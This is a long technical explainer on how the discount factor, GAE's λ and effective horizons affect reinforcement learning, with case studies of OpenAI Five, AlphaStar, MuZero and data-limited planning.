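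Schulman and colleagues explain that γ determines which values V is supposed to predict, and that λ does not affect this target. If the aim is to maximize the undiscounted total, a γ below 1 causes bias even when V is perfect, while a λ below 1 causes bias only when V is wrong. In the three-square game, an agent with γ = 0.9 and correct values therefore learns to leap whatever λ is.

The weight on later errors shrinks by a factor of γλ per step, so GAE relies on observed rewards for roughly 1/(1−γλ) steps. At λ = 0.95, raising γ from 0.998 to 0.999841 increases this number only from 19 to 20, although the effective horizon grows 12.6-fold. The next table shows how the number of steps depends on λ at γ = 0.999841, with OpenAI Five's step length. The last column assumes that V is exact and that every step contributes the same variance.

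| λ | Reach, steps | Reach, time | Variance of the estimate, relative to λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.13 s | 1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 2.7 s | 10 |
| 0.99 | 98 | 13 s | 49 |
| 0.999 | 863 | 1.9 min | 432 |
| 1 | 6,289 | 14 min | 3,145 |

In experiments with simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues got the best results with λ further from 1 than γ. For a two-legged robot learning to walk, with steps of 0.01 seconds and episodes of up to 2,000 steps, the best γ was between 0.99 and 0.995 and the best λ between 0.96 and 0.99. Setting λ = 0 caused too much bias and performed poorly. When the robot had to stand up from the floor, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well, so the extra noise from a higher λ does not always matter.

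### How information about a win reaches the opening

If advantage estimates reach 20 steps ahead, the result of a match directly affects only the estimates for its last few seconds. Estimates for earlier moves depend on V, which has to learn from later states that a position leads to a win.

Suppose V starts at 0 everywhere and an agent plays the same winning 20,000-step game over and over. Each round of training replaces every value with V(sₜ) plus the GAE estimate. With λ = 0, the first round corrects only the last state, the second corrects the state before it, and the first move gets its correct value after 20,000 rounds. With λ = 0.95, the corrected region grows by about 20 steps per round and reaches the first move after about 1,000 rounds. If each round moves the values only a tenth of the way to their targets, this takes ten times as long. Raising γ makes the first move's correct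 value larger but does not reduce the number of rounds needed to reach it.

A neural network can learn values faster, because what it learns about one state changes its estimates for similar states. Once it has learned that a large gold lead near the end usually means a win, it may predict the same from a large lead earlier on. But the policy keeps changing during training, so the correct values change too, and each correction has to propagate back to earlier states in the same way.

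Training V on complete returns avoids the delay because the result then reaches every state of the game in one round. Schulman and colleagues trained their value functions this way, and they saw no difference when they tried targets based on λ, though their robot tasks were much shorter than a Dota 2 match. However, complete returns contain the full noise of the result and can't be computed until the game ends. OpenAI Five learned from 256-step segments instead, so information from the end of a match had to pass through almost 80 segments to reach the start.

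The accuracy of V limits what the policy can learn. If a move leads to a reward 2,000 steps later, that reward has almost no direct weight in the advantage estimate at λ = 0.95. The policy learns to make the move only if V rises within the next 20 steps or so, so a longer effective horizon is of little use unless V reflects the improved position that early.

V can misjudge the absolute chance of winning with little effect on δₜ if its error is the same in neighbouring states. An error of c in both adds only (γ−1)c to δₜ, which is nearly 0. Errors that change from one step to the next are harmful. In the evenly matched game above, these differences must be small compared with 0.007, or the agent needs many games to average them out.

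Small values require still more accurate estimates. Li analyses a chain of choices that earns a reward of 1 only if every choice is right. If there are ten choices and the policy gets each one right half the time, the value at the start is 1/1,024. The agent would have to average the returns of about 2,000 complete attempts that began with a correct first choice to bring the standard error down to that choice's advantage. Each further choice doubles this number. Bootstrapping avoids the doubling, because each value is half of the next one, but only if the errors in V are small compared with these values. Li therefore proposes learning the logarithm of the value, as van Seijen and colleagues did for low discounts.

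### Results from tuning a genetic algorithm

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) tested how the discount affects two standard learning methods. Their agents controlled a genetic algorithm, which solves a problem by repeatedly changing and combining candidate solutions. The algorithm had to find a hidden string of n bits, given only the number of correct bits in each candidate. At each step, the agent chose how many candidates to create. Its reward was the improvement in correct bits minus the number of candidates evaluated. A good policy took about 67 steps for 50 bits and 150 steps for 100 bits, so the 100-step horizon of the usual γ = 0.99 was long enough for the smaller problem but not the larger one.

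One method was double DQN, a version of DQN that reduces overestimates by choosing the next action with one network and evaluating it with another. The other was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. OpenAI Five also used PPO. The table gives the average number of evaluations per bit for the best policy from each setting, so lower is better. The PPO results are for the version with rewards divided by n, which did better in most cases.

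| γ | Double DQN, 100 bits | Double DQN, 300 bits | PPO, 100 bits | PPO, 300 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.71 | 8.21 | 6.62 | 8.12 |
| 0.99 | 6.44 | 8.62 | 6.40 | 8.04 |
| 0.995 | 5.86 | 7.20 | 6.07 | 7.84 |
| 0.9998 | 5.51 | 6.13 | 6.01 | 8.08 |
| 1 | 5.50 | 6.03 | 5.97 | 8.19 |

A hand-derived policy that chooses from the same population sizes scores 5.93 and 6.30 on the two problems. Double DQN beat it on both when γ was at least 0.9998. PPO never did, and its results on the larger problem got worse above γ = 0.995.

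Nguyen and colleagues conclude that larger discount factors cover the horizon but make learning less stable. Their evidence for the loss of stability is mixed. With the plain reward, double DQN's whole learning curve was much better at γ = 0.9998 and γ = 1 than at γ = 0.99, though learning remained fairly unstable. The clearest deterioration came when they subtracted a constant from every reward to encourage exploration. On the 100-bit problem, their score for the learning curve (lower is better) rose from 0.34 at γ = 0.99 to 4.26 at γ = 1. But adding a constant b to each reward changes the value of an endless episode by b/(1−γ), so raising γ also magnified the effect of the subtraction, and the result doesn't isolate the effect of noise in the return.

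To measure the noise for PPO directly, they ran the hand-derived policy thousands of times on the 100-bit problem and compared runs of equal length. The variance of the return stayed around 20 at γ = 0.99 but rose steeply at γ = 1. Yet lowering λ did not solve PPO's problems, nor did a value network that also predicted the variance. An automatic search over seven settings, which chose λ = 0.705 and γ = 0.986, made training steadier but did not find better policies on the larger problems. Noise was probably only part of the difficulty, because PPO also tended to settle on a poor policy too early.

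### Recognizing and reducing the noise

A standard check on a value function is its explained variance,

1 − Var(G − V)/Var(G)

where G is the observed return. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a V that does no better than a constant. A low figure can mean that V is poor, but it can also mean that the result is still open. In an even match whose outcome becomes clear at a constant rate, a perfect V explains none of the variance at the first move, half of it midway and nearly all of it at the end. It is therefore best to calculate the figure separately for each stage of the game. G should also be the complete return, because a bootstrapped target partly measures whether V agrees with itself.

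If value predictions keep rising while average returns from the same states do not, errors are probably accumulating. In a game with only a terminal reward of +1 or −1, any prediction outside that range is wrong. When an agent plays against itself and neither side has a built-in advantage, the average prediction at the first move should be close to 0.

Repeating a run with different random seeds shows how much of the result is luck. If win rates vary widely between seeds, comparing two discounts with one run each is unreliable. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that training went well, because all the runs can settle on the same poor policy, as PPO's did with the plain reward in the genetic-algorithm experiments. Large gradients don't always mean poor results either. When Nguyen and colleagues subtracted a constant from the rewards, double DQN's gradients grew sharply at every γ from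 0.99 upwards, yet γ = 0.99 gave the best results.

Larger batches are the most direct remedy. Averaging over 12.6 times as many independent returns offsets a 12.6-fold increase in variance. However, steps from the same game are not independent. A batch of a million steps from 50 complete games contains only 50 game results. Larger batches can also require more total computation. In early training on Dota 2, Berner and colleagues reached a given skill level about 2.5 times as fast with eight times the batch size, using about three times as much computation.

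A better baseline reduces noise without more data. The baseline is the number that a policy gradient method subtracts from the return, usually V(sₜ). Suppose the agent is in a position that it wins 90% of the time. Without a baseline, the average squared signal is 1, because every result is +1 or −1. Subtracting the expected result, 0.8, reduces it to 0.36. When Schulman and colleagues trained a robot to stand up, a learned value function always helped compared with a baseline that depended only on the time step.

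They also updated the policy before the value function in each round. If V first fits the new data too closely, the one-step errors shrink towards 0 and the policy has nothing left to learn from. In games with hidden information, V can take inputs that the player cannot see, since the agent needs V only during training. According to Berner and colleagues, this improved the training of AlphaStar, a StarCraft II agent.

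Reward normalization solves a narrower problem. As γ rises, returns grow, and so do the network's errors and gradients. Dividing all rewards by a running estimate of the return's standard deviation keeps returns in a similar range and can prevent overly large updates, but it does not make an action's effect any larger relative to the noise. In the genetic-algorithm experiments, dividing rewards by n improved PPO's result on the 100-bit problem at γ = 1 from 6.64 to 5.97. Subtracting a constant from each reward is riskier, because it penalizes long episodes and can change which policy is best.

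Splitting a terminal reward into many smaller ones does not always help. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that when a language model receives one score for a whole response, spreading that score over all the words causes noisy updates, but dividing it too finely can amplify errors in the score. Their method first divides the score between sentences.

Repeating a run with a batch several times as large is worth trying before lowering γ or averaging over several discounts. If results vary less across seeds and the win rate improves, noise was a large part of the problem. If little changes, the cause is more likely a systematic error in V or too little exploration, and further averaging won't remove either.

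## The discount in OpenAI Five and other long-game systems

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions at Dota 2, in two straight games. It had trained for ten months, during which its developers raised its effective horizon from one minute to 14. Their reports from 2018 and 2019 describe in detail how they used discounting in a game of about 20,000 steps, but rarely isolate its effect because the team seldom changed the discount alone.

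### The rewards and their second discount

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes defend bases in opposite corners of a map. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the enemy base. OpenAI Five used a separate copy of the same neural network to control each of its heroes.

Berner and colleagues wanted the highest possible chance of beating professional players, so their task discount was 1. For training they used about 20 kinds of reward. They chose the amounts at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and later made only minor changes. These are some of them:

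| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | every hero on the team |
| Killing a creep (last hit), with its gold and experience | about 0.4 | the hero responsible |
| Dying | −1 | the hero who dies |

OpenAI Five multiplies every reward except the one for the game's result by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Destroying a barracks has a larger base reward than winning, but after scaling it earns about 1.3 at minute 30 and 0.6 at minute 45, while a win always earns 5.

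This scaling acts as a second discount on the shaped rewards. A factor of 0.6 every ten minutes equals about 0.99989 per step, so a tower that falls k steps from now counts γᵏ × 0.99989ᵏ times as much as one that falls now. At OpenAI Five's final γ of 0.999841, the two factors together give shaped rewards an effective horizon of about 3,700 steps, or eight minutes, compared with 14 minutes for the win reward, which only γ discounts.

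A debugging accident showed that an agent's chance of winning could rise with little change in its shaped reward. A team member replaced 128 of the network's learned parameters with zeros, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original. Its shaped reward stayed about the same, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had never produced the improvement.

### Learning from 34-second pieces

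Early in the project, each machine played a whole game, which could take two hours, before sending any data to the learner. By then the network had been updated thousands of times, and what it learned from the old data was often useless or harmful. The team therefore had the machines send data in pieces of 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play. In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues found that even a few minutes' delay, which left the data about eight network versions old, slowed learning considerably.

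Such short pieces are compatible with a long horizon because λ = 0.95 limits each advantage estimate to about 20 steps of observed rewards. Only about the last 20 steps of each piece, or 8% of it, therefore depend heavily on the value estimate at the cut. Berner and colleagues write that a piece must be much longer than "1/λ = 20" steps, but the correct expression is 1/(1−λ), since 1/λ is about 1.05.

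Training used an even shorter span for the network's memory. Each hero's network contained an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next, and training adjusted it by tracing errors back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) contrast this span with the hour-long games the agent could play, and give the agent's discount as 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.999841.

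### How the horizon changed during training

In its June 2018 announcement of OpenAI Five, OpenAI compared the system's half-lives with those in earlier work. The longest half-life was 0.5 seconds in the original PPO paper and 4.4 seconds for Rainbow, an Atari agent. OpenAI Five's half-life began at 46 seconds and rose to five minutes.

Those figures describe an earlier training run. The system that beat OG came from a later run, which began on June 30, five days after the announcement. During that run, the effective horizon rose from 60 to 840 seconds, which corresponds to an increase in half-life from 42 seconds to 9.7 minutes. Berner and colleagues changed settings when progress levelled off, keeping some changes and reversing others. Running each experiment separately was too expensive, and they do not claim that the settings were the best possible.

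After the match against OG, OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch with the final code and game version. This run, called Rerun, started with a horizon of 180 seconds and moved to 360 seconds after about 20 days. OpenAI also trained an agent that was rewarded only for the result of the game.

| Run | Rewards | Effective horizon | γ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | shaped, plus the result | 60 s, rising to 840 s | 0.9978 to 0.99984 | beat the world champions |
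| Rerun | shaped, plus the result | 180 s, rising to 360 s | 0.99926 to 0.99963 | won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |
| Result-only run | the result | 1 hour | 0.99996 | clearly better than a hand-written program |

### What a longer horizon gained

In the most direct test, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued training copies of it at several horizons, keeping one at 180 seconds for comparison. They then measured how often each copy beat the original agent. Longer horizons gave higher win rates up to the longest tested, between 6 and 12 minutes, but the gains became smaller as the horizon grew.

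Berner and colleagues conclude that their method could assign credit accurately over such long periods. That may be right, but a longer horizon also changes the agent's objective. A win six minutes away counts for 14% of its full value at a horizon of 180 seconds, 37% at 360 seconds and 61% at 720 seconds. The agent could have improved because winning now counted for more relative to gold and towers, even if it became no better at connecting actions with distant effects. The experiment also started from a skilled agent, so it doesn't test whether a long horizon suits a beginner. They chose this design because they expected long-range planning only in agents that already played well.

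Rerun used about a fifth of OpenAI Five's computation and its horizon never exceeded 360 seconds, yet it won more than 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five, whose horizon had reached 840 seconds. Berner and colleagues therefore list the increase from 360 to 840 seconds among the changes that proved unimportant. In the same paper, they say they believe Rerun would have kept improving, partly because its horizon had not yet reached the final setting. The two statements are compatible if the longer horizon was unnecessary for reaching that level but would have helped Rerun improve further.

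Neither statement is based on a direct comparison. Rerun had the final network and game rules from its first day, while OpenAI Five had to adapt to more than twenty major changes during training, so the difference in strength is weak evidence about the horizon's effect. The result still fits the diminishing returns in the first experiment.

Rerun also shows how much the agents could learn from shaped rewards. At a horizon of 360 seconds, the result of a 20,000-step match has a weight of only 0.0006 at the first move. OpenAI Five's final setting gave it nearly 70 times as much. Rerun must have learned its opening play almost entirely from rewards for gold, experience, towers and the like, which were evidently a good enough guide to winning.

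### Training on the result alone

For the result-only run, which had no such guide, Berner and colleagues set the horizon to one hour, so the result keeps 45% of its weight at the first move. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system in which a random player scores 0 and a gap of 8.3 points means the stronger side wins about 80% of games. The agent reached 155 and a hand-written program about 100, so the agent would win almost every game between them. OpenAI Five's final rating was about 254.

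The team had thought shaped rewards were important for successful training and was surprised that the agent learned so much without them. The agent needed far more games than one trained with shaped rewards and a 180-second horizon. It also played worse in the opening than in the later stages, where it had learned to coordinate fights.

The opening may have been weak because information about the result had to travel back through nearly 80 pieces of a game, with errors entering along the way. The change in rewards may also explain it, since the shaped rewards taught ordinary opening skills such as last hits, and removing those rewards would weaken the opening at any discount. The run changed both the rewards and the horizon, so it can't separate these effects. It does show that an agent can learn Dota 2 at γ = 0.99996.

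OpenAI had earlier also trained an agent on a one-against-one version of the game with a reward only for winning or losing. That agent learned about ten times more slowly than usual, and its progress stalled for a while in the middle of training. It reached a TrueSkill of 70, the level of semi-professional players, while the best agent with shaped rewards reached 90. These ratings are on a different scale from those for the five-player game. OpenAI did not give the discount for this run.

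### Quick wins and long defeats

Early in training, OpenAI Five favoured large group fights over building up resources. Berner and colleagues report that it could win in under 20 minutes if it got ahead. If it fell behind, it could not recover, but it often took more than 45 minutes to lose. Later versions gathered resources and avoided fights when they were losing. The final agent still used up items and powerful abilities more readily than human players, who tend to save them for a better opportunity.

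In a related habit, all five heroes stayed together on one of the map's three main paths. This brought more reward in the short term but gave up the resources on the other two. The team tried to break the habit by assigning heroes to paths at random and penalizing them for leaving. A later test showed that the penalty had made little difference.

Discounting favors fast wins and slow losses, and OpenAI Five's public record shows the same pattern. Berner and colleagues list 24 games against human teams. The 19 wins had a median length of 25 minutes, and the five losses had a median of 46. Nine of the wins ended when the opponents surrendered, but the other ten still had a median of less than 32 minutes, and the shortest loss took almost 36.

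The pattern has other explanations. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes the aggressive style to a rule in earlier games that gave every hero an invulnerable courier. The couriers kept delivering healing items, so the heroes could attack without going home to recover. Stronger opponents also resist for longer and win more often, which would make losses longer than wins at any discount factor. Isolating the discount's effect would require comparing the game lengths of agents trained with different values of γ, but Berner and colleagues report only win rates from their horizon experiment.

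OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, a major tournament, after about 51 and 45 minutes, having had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each. OpenAI concluded mainly that the agent needed more training and bug fixes, although the horizon might also seem to explain these late losses. OpenAI (2019) attributed the agent's later victory over OG to eight times as much training computation. The company had expected to need new methods such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, which divides a long task into subtasks, but found that scale was enough. The version that beat OG won 99.9% of games against the one that had played at The International, though under game rules that favoured the newer version.

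In its 2018 announcement, OpenAI cited as evidence of a long horizon that the agent would give up gold to attack towers as a group. Such attacks take time but bring control of the map. But under the rewards in the later paper, an agent that looked only a minute ahead could reasonably make the same choice. Destroying a tower gives every hero a reward of at least 2.25, more than the reward for five last hits, and two thirds of it arrives gradually as the tower loses health.

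### Plans in the network's memory

Raiman and colleagues looked for plans inside the agent. They trained small additional networks, called decoders, to use the LSTM's memory to predict future events, such as which enemy building a hero would help destroy. If a decoder can predict an attack before it begins, the memory must contain information about the attack.

A 34-second piece of a game rarely contains the event to be predicted, so Raiman and colleagues trained the decoders by bootstrapping, with a separate discount. The correct output was 1 just before the event and was multiplied by 1 − 1/900 for each step further back. Berner and colleagues report that training these decoders did not change the agent's network, except that the decoder for the winner had a small influence, so the information about buildings was already in the agent's memory.

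Tests on 1,000 self-play games showed that the agent held information about attacks 30 to 90 seconds ahead. Attacks could be predicted earlier from agents with more training. In the first game against OG, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to complete it. In the second game, they predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy base, but the prediction disappeared when an enemy hero arrived to defend the tower.

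Raiman and colleagues interpret this as planning, but a forecast can be accurate without a plan. Their decoders could also predict when the enemy, which the agent does not control, would destroy a building. A good player who sees five heroes walking towards a tower can predict an attack without having decided on one. Berner and colleagues raise the same doubt, asking whether the agent intends to attack a tower or just deals the most damage it can in the next few seconds.

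The agent may have looked further ahead than the range of 30 to 90 seconds suggests. The decoders' discount gives them a horizon of 900 steps, or two minutes, so the correct output is 0.47 for an event 90 seconds away, 0.08 for one five minutes away, and less than 0.001 for one 14 minutes away. The method could easily miss a plan that took ten minutes to carry out.

### Did the high discount make the values noisier?

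A common explanation for the gradual schedule is that a high discount factor makes value estimates noisy, so the team started with a low γ and raised it as the agent improved. Theory gives this some support, because if rewards are independent, raising the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds multiplies the variance of the complete return by 14.

With λ = 0.95, the effect on OpenAI Five's advantage estimates would have been much smaller, and most of any extra noise would have come from errors in the value function. Each update also averaged over as many as three million steps from many games, which would have reduced the noise further.

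Neither Berner and colleagues nor OpenAI's announcements report measuring value variance at different discounts. The paper discusses variance in two other contexts, neither of which involved changing γ. The first is reward sharing among heroes, which adds noise because a hero may be rewarded for something a teammate did. In small-scale tests, agents that shared no rewards learned fastest at the very beginning. The second is Divine Rapier, a powerful item that drops when its owner dies and can then be picked up by an enemy. When Rerun's agents started using it, their skill declined, and banning it allowed them to improve again. Berner and colleagues suspect that the item made rewards too variable for the value function to learn reliably.

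*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) measures the gradient noise scale in Dota 2. This scale indicates roughly how large a batch can become before adding more data brings little benefit. It was at least 10 million for the five-player game, higher than for the one-against-one game. The paper attributes the difference to the greater variety of situations in the five-player game. It also predicts that long horizons will increase the noise scale, but the Dota experiments varied only the batch size and the learning rate.

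The closest thing to a direct test, in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023), used handwritten digits instead of Dota. The agent identified one digit at each step and received an immediate reward if it was correct. The digits were independent, so an answer had no effect on later rewards. With λ = 1, the agent still credited each answer with all the discounted rewards that followed, and raising γ only added more irrelevant ones.

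They set γ = 1 − 2/(h+1) and varied h from 1 to 256, which makes the effective horizon (h+1)/2, or at most about 128 steps. Their calculation gives the variance of the policy gradient approximately as

A + B(h + 1/h − 2)

where A is the noise of the task itself and B measures the noise from crediting answers with rewards they did not cause. At h = 1, γ is 0 and the second part vanishes. For large h, the variance grows in a straight line, and the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy should do the same. In the experiment, the number needed to identify 99% of the digits did closely follow a straight line, although the fit was worse at short horizons and for larger networks.

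This confirms the mechanism under conditions chosen to make it visible. In Dota 2, later rewards often depend on the action, so a longer horizon adds useful information as well as noise, and a λ below 1 filters out much of that noise. Hilton and colleagues also trained agents on one-against-one Dota, but in those experiments they varied the network size, not the discount.

The gradual schedule has other possible explanations. An agent that can't yet win a fight gains little from planning ten minutes ahead. Raising γ also changes the values the network must predict, and a slow increase gives it time to adjust. In Rerun, Berner and colleagues spread each change of setting over one or two days. Rerun also started at three times OpenAI Five's initial horizon and became the stronger agent, so the very short early horizon was not necessary for success. The idea that a high discount made OpenAI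 Five's values noisier therefore remains a plausible inference from theory. Measuring the value function's errors at each setting in the horizon experiment would have tested it.

### Discounts in other game systems

The discounts in other systems of the period depended more on when rewards arrive than on the length of the game. AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi and Go, learned to predict the final result without a discount. Its successor MuZero, which also learns the rules of a game, uses a discount in Atari games but not in board games. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained its value function for board games on the final result, scored as −1, 0 or +1. For Atari games, where points come throughout, they used a fixed number of observed rewards followed by a value estimate, all discounted. They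 describe this as a way to handle long episodes and intermediate rewards, which AlphaZero did not have to do.

Leaving out the discount does little harm in a board game. A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, and when the only reward comes at the end, a lower γ shrinks the signal along with the noise. Both programs also search through possible continuations before each move, so they don't rely on the value function alone to evaluate long-term consequences. MuZero ran 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari.

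StarCraft II is closer to Dota 2, with games that take about ten minutes and thousands of actions. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues designed AlphaStar's reinforcement learning to maximize its win rate, which corresponds to a task discount of 1. AlphaStar also decides how long to wait before its next action, so under a discount per action, its horizon in seconds would depend on how often it acted. OpenAI Five avoided this complication because its steps were fixed.

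AlphaStar could learn long strategies from human games as well as from the results of its own. It first learned to imitate human play, which already placed it above 84% of players, and during reinforcement learning it received a penalty for moving too far from human play. Its value function could also see the opponent's side of the game, which was meant to reduce variance. When Vinyals and colleagues removed that view in a smaller experiment, the average win rate against a fixed set of opponents fell from 82% to 22%. They didn't measure the variance itself, but the size of the drop suggests that learning a long game can depend heavily on the quality of the value function.

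*Agent57* (2020) describes an Atari agent that trains with 32 discounts from 0.99 to 0.9999, which give horizons from 100 to 10,000 steps. At 15 decisions a second, the usual rate for Atari agents, these horizons last from 7 seconds to 11 minutes. The longest approaches OpenAI Five's final horizon of 14 minutes and contains more steps, because the Atari agent acts twice as often. For Procgen, a collection of simple video games with randomly generated levels, Hilton and colleagues used γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95. Their λ is the same as OpenAI Five's, but their effective horizon is 1,000 steps, less than a sixth of OpenAI Five's final setting.

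## When a horizon shorter than the task's gives a better policy

When an agent has little data, training with a discount factor below the task's can give a better policy, even when that policy is judged by the task's discount factor. The usual explanation is that the lower discount factor acts as regularization, a restriction that makes a learner follow its data less closely. Without enough regularization, a learner overfits, meaning it fits chance patterns in its sample and then does worse in new situations.

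A lower discount factor restricts an agent that plans with an estimated model by leaving it fewer policies to choose from, and an agent that learns values directly by pulling those values towards zero. Below, γe is the task's discount factor and γ is the one used in training.

### Planning with a model learned from little data

Suppose an agent must choose once between two actions, X and Y. X gives an immediate reward of 1 and Y gives none. Each action then has a 50% chance of leading to a state that gives a reward of 1 on every later step, and otherwise leads to a state that gives no reward. X therefore has the higher expected return, by 1. The agent knows the rewards but not the probabilities, so it tries each action five times and plans with the observed frequencies.

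In 38% of such samples, Y happens to reach the good state more often than X. At γ = 0.99 the good state is worth 99, so a single extra success makes Y look better by almost 19, and the agent chooses wrongly. At γ = 0.8 the good state is worth only 4, and the agent chooses wrongly in 17% of samples. At γ = 0.4 it always chooses X. But it would also choose X at γ = 0.4 if Y really reached the good state 90% of the time, and that mistake would lose 38.6 in value, measured at γe = 0.99.

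Jiang and colleagues generalize this trade-off. For fixed rewards, they count the policies that are optimal under at least one choice of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is one such policy, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward in every state, provided there are no ties. As γ rises, the set gains policies and never loses any. Close to γ = 1, a problem with 10 states and two actions has at least 256 candidates out of 1,024 possible policies. With fewer candidates, a planner has fewer ways to fit noise in its data.

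The proof that the set never loses a policy as the discount rises starts with a problem in which some policy is optimal at a low discount. The problem is then slowed down by giving every state the same fixed chance of staying put for another step. Going from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 requires a chance of about 91%. At the higher discount, every policy's value in the slowed problem is its original value times the same constant, so the same policy is still optimal.

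Their bound limits the planning loss, which is the most that the chosen policy can fall short of the best one from any starting state, judged at γe. Write H and He for the effective horizons of γ and γe, R for the largest reward, N for the number of combinations of state and action, n for the number of samples of each, and Π for the number of candidate policies. With probability at least 1 − q,

loss ≤ (He − H)R + 2H²R √(log(2NΠ/q) / 2n)

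The first term is the bias from ignoring rewards that the task counts. It disappears when γ = γe, and more data does not reduce it. The second term is the estimation error from planning with an inaccurate model. It shrinks with more data but grows at least as fast as the square of the horizon. The sum is usually smallest at an intermediate horizon, which lengthens as n grows.

The bound correctly implies that the best horizon lengthens with more data, but it doesn't give a usable value of γ. With 10 states, two actions, rewards up to 1, γe = 0.99 and q = 0.05, even a 10-step horizon doesn't minimize the bound until there are about 11,000 samples of every action in every state. In practice, far less data is enough to lengthen the best horizon.

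Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems of that size. In each, an action could lead to five of the ten states, with random probabilities. The agent estimated a model from 5, 10, 20 or 50 random walks of 10 steps each and planned with eleven discounts from 0 to 0.99. They scored its policies at γe = 0.99. The loss was typically U-shaped as a function of the planning discount, and the discount that minimized it was below 0.99 and rose with more data. The average best γ stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, which is a horizon of less than three steps, while the task's horizon is 100.

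Such short horizons work partly because the problems are so random. After a few steps, the agent's state hardly depends on what it did at the start, so ignoring later effects does little harm. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, looked for properties that limit the loss when the model is accurate. Two of these are how much the choice of action changes the probabilities of the next state and how much the best achievable value differs between states. If actions have no effect on the next state, planning with γ = 0 causes no loss. In a strategy game both quantities are large, so the change in the best horizon with the amount of data is more likely to carry over than the three-step horizon.

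The pattern also appeared in a search program that had an exact simulator but limited computing time. The program was tested on RockSample, a problem in which a robot looks for valuable rocks and episodes last hundreds of steps. With 5,000 simulated futures per decision, the program did better when it looked only a few steps ahead than when it looked further. The best search depth was greater with 20,000 simulated futures, and greater still with 100,000.

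Jiang and colleagues used cross-validation to choose γ without knowing the true problem. They split the recorded transitions into three parts, planned on two of them at each γ, and scored the policy at γe in a model built from the third. They repeated this with each part held out and averaged the scores. The method came close to the best fixed γ at every amount of data. It can mislead when data are very scarce, because a model built from a few transitions looks less random than the real task.

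### A lower discount as a penalty on large values

Methods such as DQN and PPO do not estimate transition probabilities, so the argument about candidate policies does not apply to them directly. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found a different effect in temporal-difference learning. With learning rate α, its one-step update is

change in V(s) = α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

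where s′ is the next state. Taking out a factor of γ/γe leaves

α(γ/γe)[(γe/γ)r + γeV(s′) − (γe/γ)V(s)]

The last term in the brackets equals V(s) plus a further ((γe−γ)/γ)V(s). With α′ = αγ/γe, the change is therefore

α′[(γe/γ)r + γeV(s′) − V(s)] − 2α′wV(s), where w = (γe−γ)/(2γ)

The part in brackets is an ordinary update at the task discount, with rewards multiplied by γe/γ and the learning rate by γ/γe. The rest is the contribution of a penalty wV(s)², whose slope is 2wV(s). For a neural network, both parts are multiplied by the gradient of V, so the equivalence still holds. If the two procedures start from the same parameters, their parameters remain identical at every step.

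For γe = 0.99 and γ = 0.95, the penalty weight w is about 0.021, the rewards grow by 4.2% and the learning rate falls by 4.0%. This small penalty has a large effect because bootstrapping applies it again at every step. With the scaled rewards and no penalty, a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever would have a value of 104. The penalty reduces this to 20, exactly the value at γ = 0.95.

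Amit and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps by keeping estimates consistent across states, which reduces the influence of chance errors. The penalty resembles standard L2 regularization, which penalizes the sum of the squares of all learned parameters. The two are the same if the agent keeps a separate value for each state and its data cover all states equally. They differ in a neural network because its parameters are not themselves the value estimates.

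The equivalence is less simple when the agent uses several observed rewards before bootstrapping. For m rewards, the penalty weight becomes (γeᵐ − γᵐ)/(2γᵐ), which is 0.64 for 20 steps at the same two discounts. The observed rewards are also still discounted by γ relative to one another, so in methods that use GAE, lowering γ changes their relative weights as well as penalizing V.

### When the gain is largest

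Amit and colleagues ran their first tests on a 4×4 grid. One random square gave an average reward of 1 and the others between −0.5 and 0.5, and each square had its own random chance that a move would fail. The agent used 50-step walks to estimate the values of a policy that moved at random. Across 1,000 such grids, a γ below the task's 0.99 reduced the error considerably when the agent had few walks. L2 regularization at γ = 0.99 gave a similar improvement.

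A low γ makes values too small, so the researchers also checked whether the agent ranked the squares correctly, and the results were similar. When the agent used its estimates to improve its policy over five rounds, a lower γ again helped most when data was scarce. Combining both kinds of regularization could work considerably better than using either alone.

The benefit of a lower γ depended on more than the amount of data. It was larger when the data covered all states about equally, and also when the mixing time was long, meaning that where the agent started affected its position for many steps. Amit and colleagues explain that a few slowly mixing walks cover the task poorly, which makes estimates from them noisier. *AdaGamma* (2026) also lists poorly mixed data among the conditions that make high discount factors difficult to use.

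However, slow mixing also increases the error from using a short horizon. *EVAL* (2025), which presents a method for maximizing average reward, states that the discounted solution is accurate only if the effective horizon exceeds the mixing time. The two findings are consistent if noise dominates when data are scarce and bias dominates when they are plentiful. The mixing test on the grid used only two walks, or 100 steps, which is close to the scarce-data extreme.

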